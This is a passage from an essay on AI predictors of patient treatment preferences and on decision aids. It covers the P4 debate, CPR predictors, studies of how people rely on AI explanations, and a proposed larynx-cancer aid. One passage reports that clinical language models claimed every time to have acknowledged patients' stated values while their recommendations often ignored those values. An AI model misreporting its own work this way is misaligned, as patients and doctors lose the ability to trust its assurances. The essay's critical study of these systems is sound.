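All three predicted people's answers more accurately than their partners did. The highest accuracy was 70.6 per cent, averaged over five rounds of training a model on four fifths of the data and testing it on the rest.

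That is about the same as the invented rule of always answering "yes", so the real share of people who want CPR matters. *Overestimation of Survival Rates of Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation Is Associated with Higher Preferences* analysed answers from 1,469 older adults in the same Swiss survey, and 65.2 per cent wanted CPR. If the figure was similar among the people Starke and colleagues studied, always answering "yes" would have been right about 65 per cent of the time, and the best model would have been correct for five or six more people in every hundred.

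The comparison with partners may also make the models look better than they are. Partners in the Swiss survey could answer "don't know", and if those answers count as mistakes, a program that always guesses has an advantage. The study is good evidence that machine learning can find some useful information in such data, but not that it can identify most of the people who would refuse CPR.

### A model of one patient

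Rid and Wendler's predictor would give the same answer for any two patients with the same recorded characteristics. In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) proposed a version that uses data from the individual patient instead, which they call the P4. Developers would fine-tune a general language model on material such as the patient's emails, social media posts, medical records and interview answers, in the hope that it would answer questions about treatment as the patient would have.

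In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026), many of the same researchers reply to their critics. They say nobody has yet completed and formally tested a detailed prototype of the P4, though they are working on one. They are encouraged by Starke and colleagues' results and by the study in which AI agents based on two-hour interviews answered survey questions. They write that if a P4 reached "something like 85% accuracy", it would do much better than most surrogates.

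But the interview study's 85 per cent was relative to how consistently people repeated their own answers. If they did so 80 per cent of the time, an agent with that score would be right only 68 per cent of the time (0.85 × 0.80), the same as surrogates. Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, adds that those agents were given the whole interview each time they answered. A fine-tuned model answers without the transcript, and Marchegiani expects it to be less accurate.

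Medical records may be a poor source too. *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients*, a 2026 review, cites a study in which the care orders in patients' records matched the patients' expressed wishes only 30.2 per cent of the time. A model trained on such records could learn to predict what doctors wrote down instead of what patients wanted.

### Learning from answers to dilemmas

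Another approach is to ask people about medical dilemmas while they can still answer. In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, Sim, Quek and colleagues (2025) had 15 people in Singapore, all over 40, train an AI agent to make CPR decisions for them. Participants first chose what mattered to them, such as independence or time with family, and rated how much pain and expense they would accept for a longer life. They then worked through five scenarios, from a treatable infection to the last weeks of a terminal illness.

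In each scenario, participants first decided whether they would want CPR, then saw the recommendation of the agent, which ran on GPT-4o. They said whether they agreed with the agent and what it had missed, and the researchers added this feedback to its instructions for the next scenario.

Participants agreed with 65 of the agent's 75 recommendations (86.7 per cent). But in nine of those 65 cases, they had first chosen the opposite and changed their minds after reading the agent's reasoning. The agent therefore matched their first choice in only 56 cases, or about 75 per cent. The lower figure is the relevant one for predicting the wishes of patients who can no longer object.

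Twelve of the 15 participants wanted CPR in the first scenario, and 12 refused it in the last. A rule that predicted the majority's choice in each scenario would have matched 53 of the 75 choices, only three fewer than the agent did. That figure slightly overstates the rule's accuracy, because the majorities come from the same choices the rule is predicting. But the experiment is too small to show that the agent learned much about what made each person different.

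The National University of Singapore's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)*, a project page for such a system, cites the higher figure, 86.7 per cent agreement in an early prototype. The planned "co-pilot" would learn from a person's answers to scenarios, show which values lay behind each recommendation and point out inconsistencies. It is meant partly to help people think through their decisions, so it may be a benefit if the co-pilot changes their minds, but their agreement with it would then be a poor measure of its accuracy.

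### Can language models tell patients apart?

A better test is whether a model predicts different choices for patients who want different things. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues gave GPT-4 some of a patient's choices between cancer treatments and asked it to predict others. The treatments differed in survival, side effects and cost. Accuracy was 53 per cent when the model was given five earlier choices, barely better than a coin toss, but rose to 64 per cent with ten and about 70 per cent with 28.

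In a second study, *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?* (2026), the same team tested GPT-4 on choices between donor kidneys. The kidneys differed in how long they would work well, how long they would work poorly and how long the patient would have to wait. GPT-4 predicted the patient's choice correctly 75.5 per cent of the time after seeing one of their earlier choices and 80 per cent after seeing five. The improvement suggests that the extra choices helped, though the scores are less impressive if most patients preferred the same kidney in many pairs.

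Both studies used synthetic patients, whose answers the researchers generated from statistical models of real patients' choices. In the kidney study, each synthetic patient had fixed preferences plus some randomness. Real patients are probably harder to predict because they may change their minds, misunderstand a question or care about something the researchers left out.

Simple models can predict a person's choices better than language models given the same information. *Who Gets the Kidney?* gave language models 20 examples of how a person had allocated kidneys between patients. The examples led to little or no consistent improvement in predicting that person's other choices. A small neural network trained on the same 20 examples was right 82 per cent of the time, so the examples contained useful information about the person. But these were moral judgments about other people, and someone's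 choices about her own treatment may follow a different pattern.

Language models can also give too little weight to values that a patient states. *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (2026) added a sentence about the patient's values to descriptions of medical cases, such as that quality of life mattered more to her than length of life. Four models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, then rated from 1 to 5 how aggressive their recommended treatment was. Their recommendations changed only modestly with the patient's values, and differed between models when she stated none. If a hospital used one of these models for patients who couldn't speak, the model's default could therefore influence the recommendation more than the patient's values did.

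### Which wishes should the prediction match?

All of these tests compare predictions with what people say while they can still decide, but those answers may be based on mistaken beliefs. Only 9.3 per cent of the older Swiss adults knew roughly how likely a 70-year-old was to survive CPR outside hospital, and those who overestimated the chances were more likely to want it. A program could correctly predict that a man would say "yes" to CPR, even though he would have said "no" if he had known the odds.

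The philosopher Ben Schwan asked whether the P4 should predict the choice a patient would actually make or the one that best fits her values. Earp and colleagues chose the one that best fits her values. They don't think doctors should withhold intravenous drugs from an unconscious patient who had always refused injections because of a morbid fear of needles. This is reasonable, but it makes the P4 much harder to test, because a prediction that ignored her fear would count as wrong when compared with what she had said she would choose.

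A patient's wishes may also change before she loses capacity. Sim and colleagues found that nine of their 15 participants revised at least one preference during a single session. Their views on which activities made life worthwhile were fairly stable, but their goals for treatment and the pain and expense they would accept changed more often. One woman lowered her ratings for acceptable pain and expense from 5 to 1 after reading about a patient who had to move into a nursing home. Some participants changed their settings to steer the agent, so not every revision reflects a change of mind.

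A hypothetical example shows how such changes affect accuracy. Suppose a program is right about 80 per cent of the wishes people state when healthy, and 20 per cent of people have reversed their wishes by the time they fall ill. If the reversals are unrelated to the program's mistakes, it will be right about 68 per cent of the later wishes (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Under the same assumption, surrogates who were right about 68 per cent of the earlier wishes would be right about 61 per cent of the later ones. The program's lead would shrink from 12 points to about 7, and it could disappear if surrogates had noticed patients changing their minds.

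It is hard to predict how illness will change someone's wishes. People often adapt to illness better than they expect, which might make them more willing to accept treatment. But the 2026 review of very old patients cites a study in which most seriously ill patients thought that incontinence, depending on a breathing or feeding tube, or needing constant care would be as bad as death or worse.

Earp and colleagues accept that nobody can be sure what an incapacitated patient would have wanted. If she dies, she can't confirm the prediction, and if she recovers, the illness may have changed what she values. They suggest studying people who are close to losing capacity. Researchers could predict these people's wishes from older data, ask them what they want shortly before they lose capacity, and ask again if they recover. Unlike a single survey, such a study would show how long a recorded wish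 remains a good guide.

### Data about other people

Critics of Rid and Wendler's predictor say it fails to respect the patient as an individual, however accurate it is. Suppose a program recommends withdrawing life support from a devout woman because most people of her age and education would want that. Even if she would have agreed, the recommendation wasn't based on anything she believed.

The P4 is supposed to answer this objection by using the patient's own data. But Villiger's argument about parenthood applies here too, since predicting a decision about a ventilator from an email about religion usually relies on data about other people. Marchegiani imagines a model that has learned that people who order Chinese takeaways and watch horror films tend to refuse life support. Such a model would use facts about the patient, but it wouldn't base its prediction on her values.

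Surrogates also rely on generalisations. A son may assume that his mother would refuse a feeding tube because she was always independent, a connection he has partly learned from other independent people. Unlike a predictor, he can explain the connection, and other relatives can question it. Earp and colleagues add that doctors often use treatments without fully understanding why they work, so it would be too strict to demand certainty from a predictor when surrogates aren't certain either.

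### Imitation without understanding

Georg Starke and Ralf Jox, who later helped build the Swiss predictor, doubted that a language model could apply the reasoning behind a patient's preferences. They thought this required close knowledge of the patient's life. They also feared that a fine-tuned model might revert to the views most common in its original training data, even when the patient had disagreed with them.

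Earp and colleagues reply that a prediction can be useful without understanding. If a man's family knows that he would refuse treatment if he were in a coma with less than a 25 per cent chance of full recovery, they can follow his wishes without knowing his reasons. Earp and colleagues treat the second worry as a technical problem, since developers can control how strongly fine-tuning changes a model. Whether this works still has to be tested.

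They also suggest that a P4 could give reasons for its predictions that people could check. For example, it might cite a 1990 email in which a patient called John wrote that he would never want to be kept alive if he couldn't communicate. The email might not be what produced the prediction, but John's family could read it and judge it for themselves. It would be useful to them whether or not the model interpreted it correctly, so they might not need the model's prediction at all.

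### Unnecessary or unhelpful?

Marchegiani argues that the P4 is either unnecessary or unhelpful. If a patient's messages and records contain clear evidence of what she would want, the people making the decision could look at that evidence directly. Without such evidence, the P4's prediction will be based on patterns learned from other people, even though it will appear to reflect her own wishes.

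Her example is Alice, who is unconscious after a car crash. Life support might save her, but she would be completely paralysed. Suppose that a month earlier she had told a close friend that she could imagine nothing worse than being paralysed, brain-damaged and attached to a machine. A P4 might correctly predict that she would refuse life support, but her family would learn more from knowing about the conversation, including how recent and serious it was.

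In a harder version, Alice has spent years telling her family that withdrawing life support is a sin, but recently admitted to a friend that she is losing her faith. Marchegiani expects a fine-tuned model to repeat the older view because it appears in far more messages. The P4's designers have suggested training more heavily on the most important material. Marchegiani replies that if we already know which messages are important, we can read them ourselves.

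Marchegiani proposes a search tool instead, the Patient Preference Retriever. It would find relevant statements and show them in the patient's own words, with dates and sources, sorted into those for and against a treatment. The family and doctors would then decide what the statements meant. She admits the tool would be worse for privacy. A search for Alice's views on life support might reveal an affair, or something a friend had told her in confidence.

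Earp and colleagues published their replies a month before Marchegiani's paper, so they don't address her dilemma directly. The best answer may be that unclear evidence can still be useful. Suppose that 30 per cent of people would refuse life support in Alice's position, and that she once made three unrelated remarks, each twice as likely to come from someone who would refuse as from someone who would accept. One remark raises the probability that she would refuse only to about 46 per cent, but all three together raise it to about 77 per cent. A program could combine dozens of such clues, which would be difficult for a grieving family.

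But the program would have to study other people to know that each remark was twice as likely to come from someone who would refuse treatment, so the earlier objection applies here too. It also partly applies to the search tool. In Marchegiani's example, the tool lists Alice's registration as an organ donor as evidence against treatment and a remark that her faith is important to her as evidence for it. Neither is about life support, so sorting them this way depends on assumptions about what donors and religious people tend to want. The search tool's advantage is that her family can see the remark and reject the assumption.

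### Is a correct prediction enough?

The philosopher Marco Annoni argues that even a perfect prediction wouldn't preserve a patient's autonomy. As Marchegiani explains, Annoni thinks autonomy requires a person to take part in the decision, or at least to have expressed her wishes in a deliberate act such as signing an advance directive. Liking or fearing something is different from deciding, so a woman may have told friends she dreaded hospitals without ever deciding to refuse treatment.

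Earp and colleagues think that a prediction based on what a patient said and did still connects her care to her values, and so respects the autonomy she used to have. Annoni's distinction is important, but these cases lack a deliberate decision. Somebody still has to choose a treatment, and using good evidence of what the patient wanted seems better than ignoring it. Annoni's argument is more persuasive against treating the prediction as her consent.

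Surrogates seem to want help without giving up control. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* interviewed 26 people who had acted as surrogates, and 21 supported the idea of a predictor. But they thought surrogates should decide how to use it, and some feared that hospitals might use it to deny expensive care. The other five would not use one because they had based their decisions on the patient's best interests. Earp and colleagues would make the P4 optional and leave responsibility with the family and doctors. Its critics still worry that relatives would find it hard to disagree with a computer's prediction of what the patient wanted.

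Funer and Hempeler would rather invest more in digital tools that help people plan their care while they can still decide. Earp and colleagues reply that decades of effort have persuaded too few people to write advance directives, and they cite a review that found no evidence that such planning influences treatment at the end of life. But the two approaches can be combined. Angela Ballantyne and Rochelle Style have suggested that a P4 could draft a person's advance directive for her to correct and approve. Her approval would be the kind of deliberate act that Annoni asks for, and her corrections would show where the predictions were wrong.

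The nine reversals in Sim and colleagues' experiment suggest that some people might approve a draft just because it sounds convincing. If our patient used such a tool before her radiotherapy, it could record her own answer to each question before showing her its prediction. Her doctors could then see what she wanted before the tool could influence her, and whether she later changed her mind.

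## How should a decision aid be built so that people can understand it and trust it when they should?

Our patient can still decide for herself between surgery and radiotherapy, so a program doesn't have to predict her choice to help her. It could recommend a treatment, set out the evidence for each, or help her work out how much her voice matters to her. Any such program will sometimes be wrong. People show appropriate reliance if they follow a program's advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong.

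### Measuring reliance

Asking people whether they trust a system doesn't show whether they rely on it appropriately, since they may trust it only because it agrees with them. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured what people did with an AI's advice. In most of the experiments, participants answered a question alone, saw the advice and could then change their answer.

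If a person and a program agree from the start, we learn little from her final answer about how she uses advice. Suppose instead that a doctor and a program disagree about 40 scans, and that one of the two is right about each scan. The counts below are invented.

| Doctor's first answer | Program's advice | Doctor's final answer | Number of scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | 20 |
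| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 5 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 6 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 9 |

*Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives formulas for two scores based on such counts. Relative AI reliance is how often the doctor switches to the advice when it is right and she was wrong, here 20/25, or 0.8. Relative self-reliance is how often she keeps her own answer when she was right and the advice is wrong, here 6/15, or 0.4. A doctor who always followed the advice would score 1 on AI reliance and 0 on self-reliance. This doctor ends up right about 26 of the 40 scans, only one more than if she had always followed it.

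### Do explanations help people reject wrong advice?

Designers often add explanations hoping that people will notice bad reasoning, but early results were disappointing. In a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, Vaccaro and colleagues found that people working with AI did worse on average than whichever of the two did better alone. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people difficult factual questions along with a language model's answers. Explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. Links to sources increased acceptance of right answers by less than explanations did, but reduced acceptance of wrong ones.

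The problem persists with more recent models. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people whether used cars were overpriced and gave them advice from GPT-5.1 that was right three quarters of the time. Some participants saw only the model's verdict. Others also saw its separate assessments of the photographs and the specifications, a written explanation, or both.

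People who saw everything followed right advice 77.4 per cent of the time, compared with 67.8 per cent for those who saw only the verdict. They also followed wrong advice more often (64.6 against 56.2 per cent), though that difference could be due to chance. They were more accurate overall (66.9 against 61.8 per cent) because most of the advice was right. If it had been right for only a quarter of the cars, and each group had still followed right and wrong advice at the rates above, those who saw everything would have been less accurate (about 46 against 50 per cent).

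Seeing the separate assessments made people more likely to follow the advice when the assessments agreed, even though the researchers had chosen the cars so that agreement did not indicate accuracy. A decision aid could mislead our patient in the same way by telling her that her diary, questionnaire and past choices all point to radiotherapy, because all three might reflect the same mistaken belief about life after surgery.

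Presenting both sides may work better. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) showed people a language model's answers to hard science and mathematics problems. Half of the answers were wrong, and few participants could solve the problems themselves.

| What people saw with the problem | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Difference |
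|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points |
| Answer and arguments for it | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 points |
| Answer and the model's full written reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 points |
| Answer and a summary of that reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 points |
| Answer and arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points |

Palod and colleagues conclude that people got better at telling right answers from wrong ones only when they saw arguments for and against. Their figures don't fully support this, because the difference in the last column was just as large for people who saw the model's full reasoning. People who saw the two-sided arguments did accept the fewest wrong answers, which matters most when a mistake would have serious consequences. But each group had only 25 people, and the fall from 54.2 to 46.9 per cent amounts to about seven judgments, so that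 drop could easily be due to chance.

The best result for explanations comes from *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026). Participants answered verbal logic questions with advice from ChatGPT-5 that was right 60 per cent of the time. Those who saw only the model's answer were right 48.5 per cent of the time, while those who also read its explanation were right 72.5 per cent, better than the model alone. The group that read explanations followed correct advice more often, and also found the correct answer more often when the advice was wrong (47.5 against 27.5 per cent).

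In visual puzzles, however, explanations from an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did not improve accuracy, though in one experiment they made people more confident. The results may differ because a reader can check an argument about a short text line by line, while checking an explanation of a visual puzzle may require solving most of the puzzle again. But the models also differed, and each group in the main comparisons had only 20 people.

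If explanations help because people can check them, a decision aid should give our patient reasons she can compare with what she knows. She can judge whether "you said you would give up five years of life to keep your voice" is true, but not whether "patients with your profile usually choose radiotherapy" is. The reasons it gives also have to be the ones that produced the recommendation.

Making people think before they accept advice can also help. Raees and Papangelis report that this improved how people relied on AI in some experiments, whereas showing them how uncertain the AI was made no difference. But 20 of the 22 experiments they reviewed used people without relevant expertise, and almost half set tasks unrelated to what the participants knew. A patient deciding about her own larynx has much more reason to think carefully than those participants did, but she may also be too frightened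 or tired to do so.

### When nobody can look up the right answer

All these scores depend on knowing which advice was right. Three car experts supplied the right answers for Mishra and colleagues, but no expert can look up our patient's v. *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (2021), a survey of earlier experiments, notes that most of them used tasks with objective answers. It adds that accuracy may be a poor measure when the answer depends on the person, as in music recommendation.

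The obvious substitutes for a right answer all have problems. If researchers treated the patient's first choice as right, an aid that changed her mind by correcting a survival figure she had misheard would seem to have misled her. If they asked her a year later whether she was satisfied, she might say yes whichever treatment she had received.

They could also measure how far the advice moved her. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes a measure called weight of advice, which suits answers on a continuous scale. If our patient puts v at 0.5, sees an estimate of 0.8 and changes her answer to 0.65, she has moved half of the way to the estimate, so the weight is 0.5. This measures how much the program influenced her, but not whether the influence was good for her.

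Researchers could partly answer this by giving some participants wrong advice in a study of hypothetical choices. Participants would first say how they weigh keeping their voice against survival. Half would then get a recommendation based on their own answers, and the other half would get one based on a stranger's answers that favoured the opposite treatment. If 80 per cent accepted advice based on their own answers and 75 per cent accepted advice based on a stranger's, people would be following the aid almost regardless of whether it matched their stated values. This test would show whether people can recognise advice that contradicts those values, though the values may themselves be mistaken.

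### Do clinical models act on the values patients state?

Even a patient who is good at judging advice needs a program that responds to what she says. The four models tested in Sanjay Basu's *The Value Sensitivity Gap* adjusted their recommendations only modestly to patients' stated values. The two test cases, based on real medical notes, were a patient having chemotherapy and a patient with chest discomfort. Each case included either one of twelve statements about the patient's values, such as a preference for the safest option, or no stated preference.

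When the patient expressed no preference, the models' defaults differed. On a five-point scale of how aggressive the treatment was, GPT-5.2 averaged 3.5, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 3.0, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Pro both averaged 2.0. GPT-5.2's default was also more aggressive for the heart case (4) than for the cancer case (3).

When the patient did state a preference, the average change ranged from about 0.5 points for Gemini to 1.1 for DeepSeek, out of a possible 4. Eight of the statements should have made the recommended treatment either more or less aggressive. DeepSeek's recommendations moved in the expected direction for all eight, and Gemini's for five. Yet every model reported acknowledging the patient's values every time, so patients and doctors couldn't rely on that assurance.

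Basu also tried six changes to the instructions, using GPT-5.2 and the heart case, but none had a statistically significant effect. Asking the model to score each treatment against several criteria and asking it to report its own default leanings first each increased the number of shifts in the expected direction from four to five out of eight. Asking it to list the patient's values before making a recommendation slightly reduced how much its ratings changed.

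In this small pilot study, Basu ran each combination only once, and the models rated their own recommendations. A small change can also be correct. At odds of 0.6 and 0.4, the recommendation should switch only when v crosses two thirds, so it should stay the same for a patient whose v rises from 0.7 to 0.9 but reverse for one whose v rises from 0.6 to 0.7. A more precise test would give the models these odds and a stated v, and check whether their recommendations switch at two thirds.

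### Recommending the predicted favourite

The simplest aid predicts which option a person would prefer and recommends it. This works well when there are too many options to consider and mistakes do little harm. Villiger argues that a viewer can rationally accept a streaming service's suggestion even if a better film exists, because finding it might not be worth the time.

Recommendations can also help experts. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) tested how different kinds of AI advice affected physicians treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Physicians who saw a recommended treatment chose the best one 56.3 per cent of the time, compared with 42.9 per cent for those who saw a list of options to avoid. Always following the recommendations would have led to the best treatment only 31.8 per cent of the time,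 so the physicians apparently used the good ones and rejected many of the bad ones. However, the experiment did not clearly show that they did better than physicians without AI.

Our patient has no such experience. The main weakness of this design is that it can recommend a choice she would make only by mistake. If she would choose radiotherapy because she has misheard the odds, an accurate program will predict that choice and recommend it. Repeated recommendations may also change what people like, which can make the program seem more accurate than it was at first.

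### Giving evidence for and against

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), the computer scientist Tim Miller proposed that AI systems should often make no recommendation. In his design, "evaluative AI", the person picks an option and the system gives evidence for and against it. The system may rule out unlikely options or suggest new ones, but the person decides what to look at and when.

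The evidence for this design is mixed. In *Towards the New XAI*, Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) found that people made more accurate decisions with it than with recommendations and depended less on the AI, though they rejected correct advice slightly more often. In *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024), people could ask for evidence about each option but made little use of it, and their decisions did not improve significantly.

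*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) compared five designs, with and without recommendations, in an experiment where 290 people judged whether a text contained a certain theme. It measured how well people could detect the theme separately from how readily they said it was there. This distinction matters for a medical aid because two designs could be equally accurate overall while one made patients more willing to accept surgery.

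Evaluative AI is most useful when someone has a theory to test and knows enough to interpret the evidence, as a doctor making a diagnosis does. Its main weakness is that people may not look at the evidence. It is also harder to use when a choice depends on values. For example, a list of points against surgery would include losing one's voice, but how much that matters depends on the patient's values. If the program assigns a weight to that loss, the weight replaces the judgment she was supposed to make.

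### Helping people clarify their values

Hospitals already use patient decision aids, which are leaflets, videos or websites that describe the options and usually ask patients what matters most to them. They have far more trial evidence behind them than any of the AI designs. Dawn Stacey and colleagues combined 209 trials in a 2024 review for Cochrane, which reviews medical research. Compared with usual care, decision aids improved patients' knowledge by about 12 points out of 100. They also gave patients a more accurate idea of the risks, and probably made them more likely to be well informed and to choose in line with their values.

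The improvements in knowledge are the easiest to interpret because the questions have right answers. To judge whether a choice fits a patient's values, researchers have to rely on what she says they are. An exercise that led her to care more about her voice and then to choose radiotherapy would therefore look like a success, even though it had changed her values. She also can't learn what living without a voice would be like by clarifying her present values.

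A language model could make these exercises more flexible by asking follow-up questions. Villiger thinks that talking to such a system can lead people to insights the system didn't have, as talking to a friend or a coach can. It could also help someone commit to one of two options that are on a par. But the model's questions might influence the person's answers. Also, most of the trials in the Cochrane review tested fixed materials that doctors could check in advance.

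### Correcting people's mistakes

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has proposed "choice engines", AI systems that recommend options based on what people care about while correcting for missing information and biases. For example, someone buying a car may look at the price and ignore the cost of fuel. A choice engine could add up both costs over the years she expects to keep the car, then recommend models that are the right size and colour for her. She could still buy any other car.

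This design works well when the goal is clear and the mistake is easy to identify, since few people would object to having their fuel costs added up correctly. It is riskier when the system has to decide whether an unusual choice is a mistake. A choice engine might attribute our patient's refusal of surgery to excessive fear of the operation, when she cares enough about her voice to accept the lower odds. Sunstein also warns that self-interested designers could use such systems to exploit people's biases.

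### An aid for the patient with cancer of the larynx

The best aid for our patient would probably combine parts of these designs. It would correct factual mistakes, as a choice engine does, and show evidence about both treatments, but leave v to her. The figures below are invented, like the odds in the original example.

The aid would first ask her which treatment she leans towards and why. It would then explain that three years after surgery, 60 out of 100 people are alive and 40 have died, while three years after radiotherapy, 40 are alive and 60 have died. It would give both numbers because people respond differently to chances of living and chances of dying. It would also ask what she thinks her own chances are, in case she misheard the figures or doesn't believe them.

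Next, the aid would explain the two-thirds threshold without asking her for a number. It would put two questions to her, a standard gamble and a time trade-off:

- Would you rather live without your voice for certain, or take a gamble with two chances in three of living with your voice and one chance in three of dying?
- Would you rather live for 15 years without your voice, or for 10 years with it?

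If her v is above two thirds, she should prefer life without her voice both times, and the arithmetic favours surgery. If it is below two thirds, she should choose the gamble and the 10 years, and the arithmetic favours radiotherapy. The two methods often disagree, so her two answers may conflict. The aid should then show her the conflict and explain the possible reasons for it, because averaging the answers would hide it.

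The threshold is also less precise than it looks. It is the chance of surviving radiotherapy divided by the chance of surviving surgery. If each chance could be five percentage points too high or too low, the threshold could be anywhere from 0.35/0.65, or 0.54, to 0.45/0.55, or 0.82. The aid would show this whole range. If our patient's v is 0.4, radiotherapy is better for her anywhere in the range, but if it is 0.7, the better treatment depends on which survival figures are right.

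Radiotherapy can also affect swallowing and breathing, so her life after it may be worse than before. If she puts life after radiotherapy at 0.9 on her scale, surgery becomes better when v exceeds 0.9 × 2/3, or 0.6. The aid should therefore ask about both outcomes and describe effects on swallowing and breathing as well as speech, especially since the former patients surveyed by Upton and colleagues gave swallowing the most weight.

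The aid would then report how people who lost their voices rate their lives. Suppose the hospital removed the larynx of 100 people, 60 were alive three years later, and 50 of those answered a questionnaire. Of these 50, 35 put v at about 0.8 and 15 put it at about 0.3. The aid would show the two groups separately, because nobody's answer was close to the average of 0.65. It would also mention the ten survivors who didn't answer. Depending on how those ten feel, the share of survivors who put v at about 0.8 could be from 58 per cent (35/60) to 75 per cent (45/60).

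It would also show who these people were. Perhaps 40 of the 50 had already retired, only two had been teachers, and 30 had tumours that left surgery as the only reasonable option. Our patient could see that most had not faced her choice or depended on their voices for work. If she wanted to meet some of them, she would choose people from both groups.

The aid should plainly state its limits in her case. It can't predict which of the two groups she would join, or show whether a higher v after surgery would mean that her life had become better than she expected or only that she missed her voice less. It also can't determine how much weight she should give to the values she might have later.

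She could then enter a range for v, or decline to. If she entered 0.4 to 0.6, surgery would score between 0.24 and 0.36, and the aid would show that radiotherapy's 0.40 is higher throughout. If she entered 0.6 to 0.8, surgery would score between 0.36 and 0.48, and the aid would show that either option could score higher. The screen would display the actual calculation behind the result, so she or her doctor could check it. A language model could explain unfamiliar words, but ordinary software should do the arithmetic so that the model's default leanings don't affect the result.

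This design is demanding for someone who has just learned she has cancer. Some patients would rather have a doctor decide, so the aid should let them stop after the survival figures and ask for a recommendation. Researchers would also need to compare the aid with a good leaflet, because the extra questions might tire or confuse people without improving their choices.

### When the program should decline to predict

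Cohen and colleagues give some evidence that an AI system can help more if it is left out of some decisions. For the visual puzzles, they calculated how accurate the answers would have been if a program's answer had counted only when it clearly favoured one option, and the person's own answer had counted otherwise. Accuracy would have been 69.5 per cent, compared with 60.5 per cent when people saw the program's probabilities and decided for themselves. They calculated this after the experiment, and nobody used the rule while solving the puzzles.

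The same rule could fail in a hospital. A program might estimate a 95 per cent probability that our patient will choose surgery just because nearly all patients follow their surgeon's advice. To recommend surgery on the basis of her values, it would need to estimate a high probability that her v is above the threshold.

Suppose it estimates her v at 0.75, with errors that follow a bell-shaped curve with a standard deviation of 0.1. There is still about a one-in-five chance that her v is below two thirds, which would make radiotherapy better for her. Halving the standard deviation would reduce that chance to about one in twenty. Current programs are unlikely to be that precise. The digital twins that Peng and colleagues tested missed people's answers by about a quarter of the scale on average. With errors of up to that size, her true v could be anywhere from 0.5 to 1.

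The program should also decline to predict her later values if it has data on very few people like her. If it has data on only ten similar patients and seven of them put v at 0.8, the share among all such patients could plausibly be anywhere from about 35 to 93 per cent. It should also decline if her treatment differs from the ones in its records, or if she mentions something the records don't cover, such as a religious duty to sing. In these cases it can still give her the survival figures and the former patients' answers, as long as it doesn't present them as a prediction about her.

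In other cases, more data wouldn't help. If her present and later values favour different treatments, the program can show her both results but shouldn't recommend either treatment. If she remains torn after many questions, she may have no settled preference for it to predict. And if she would rather not see a prediction before making up her mind, the program shouldn't show her one, even if it would probably be right.
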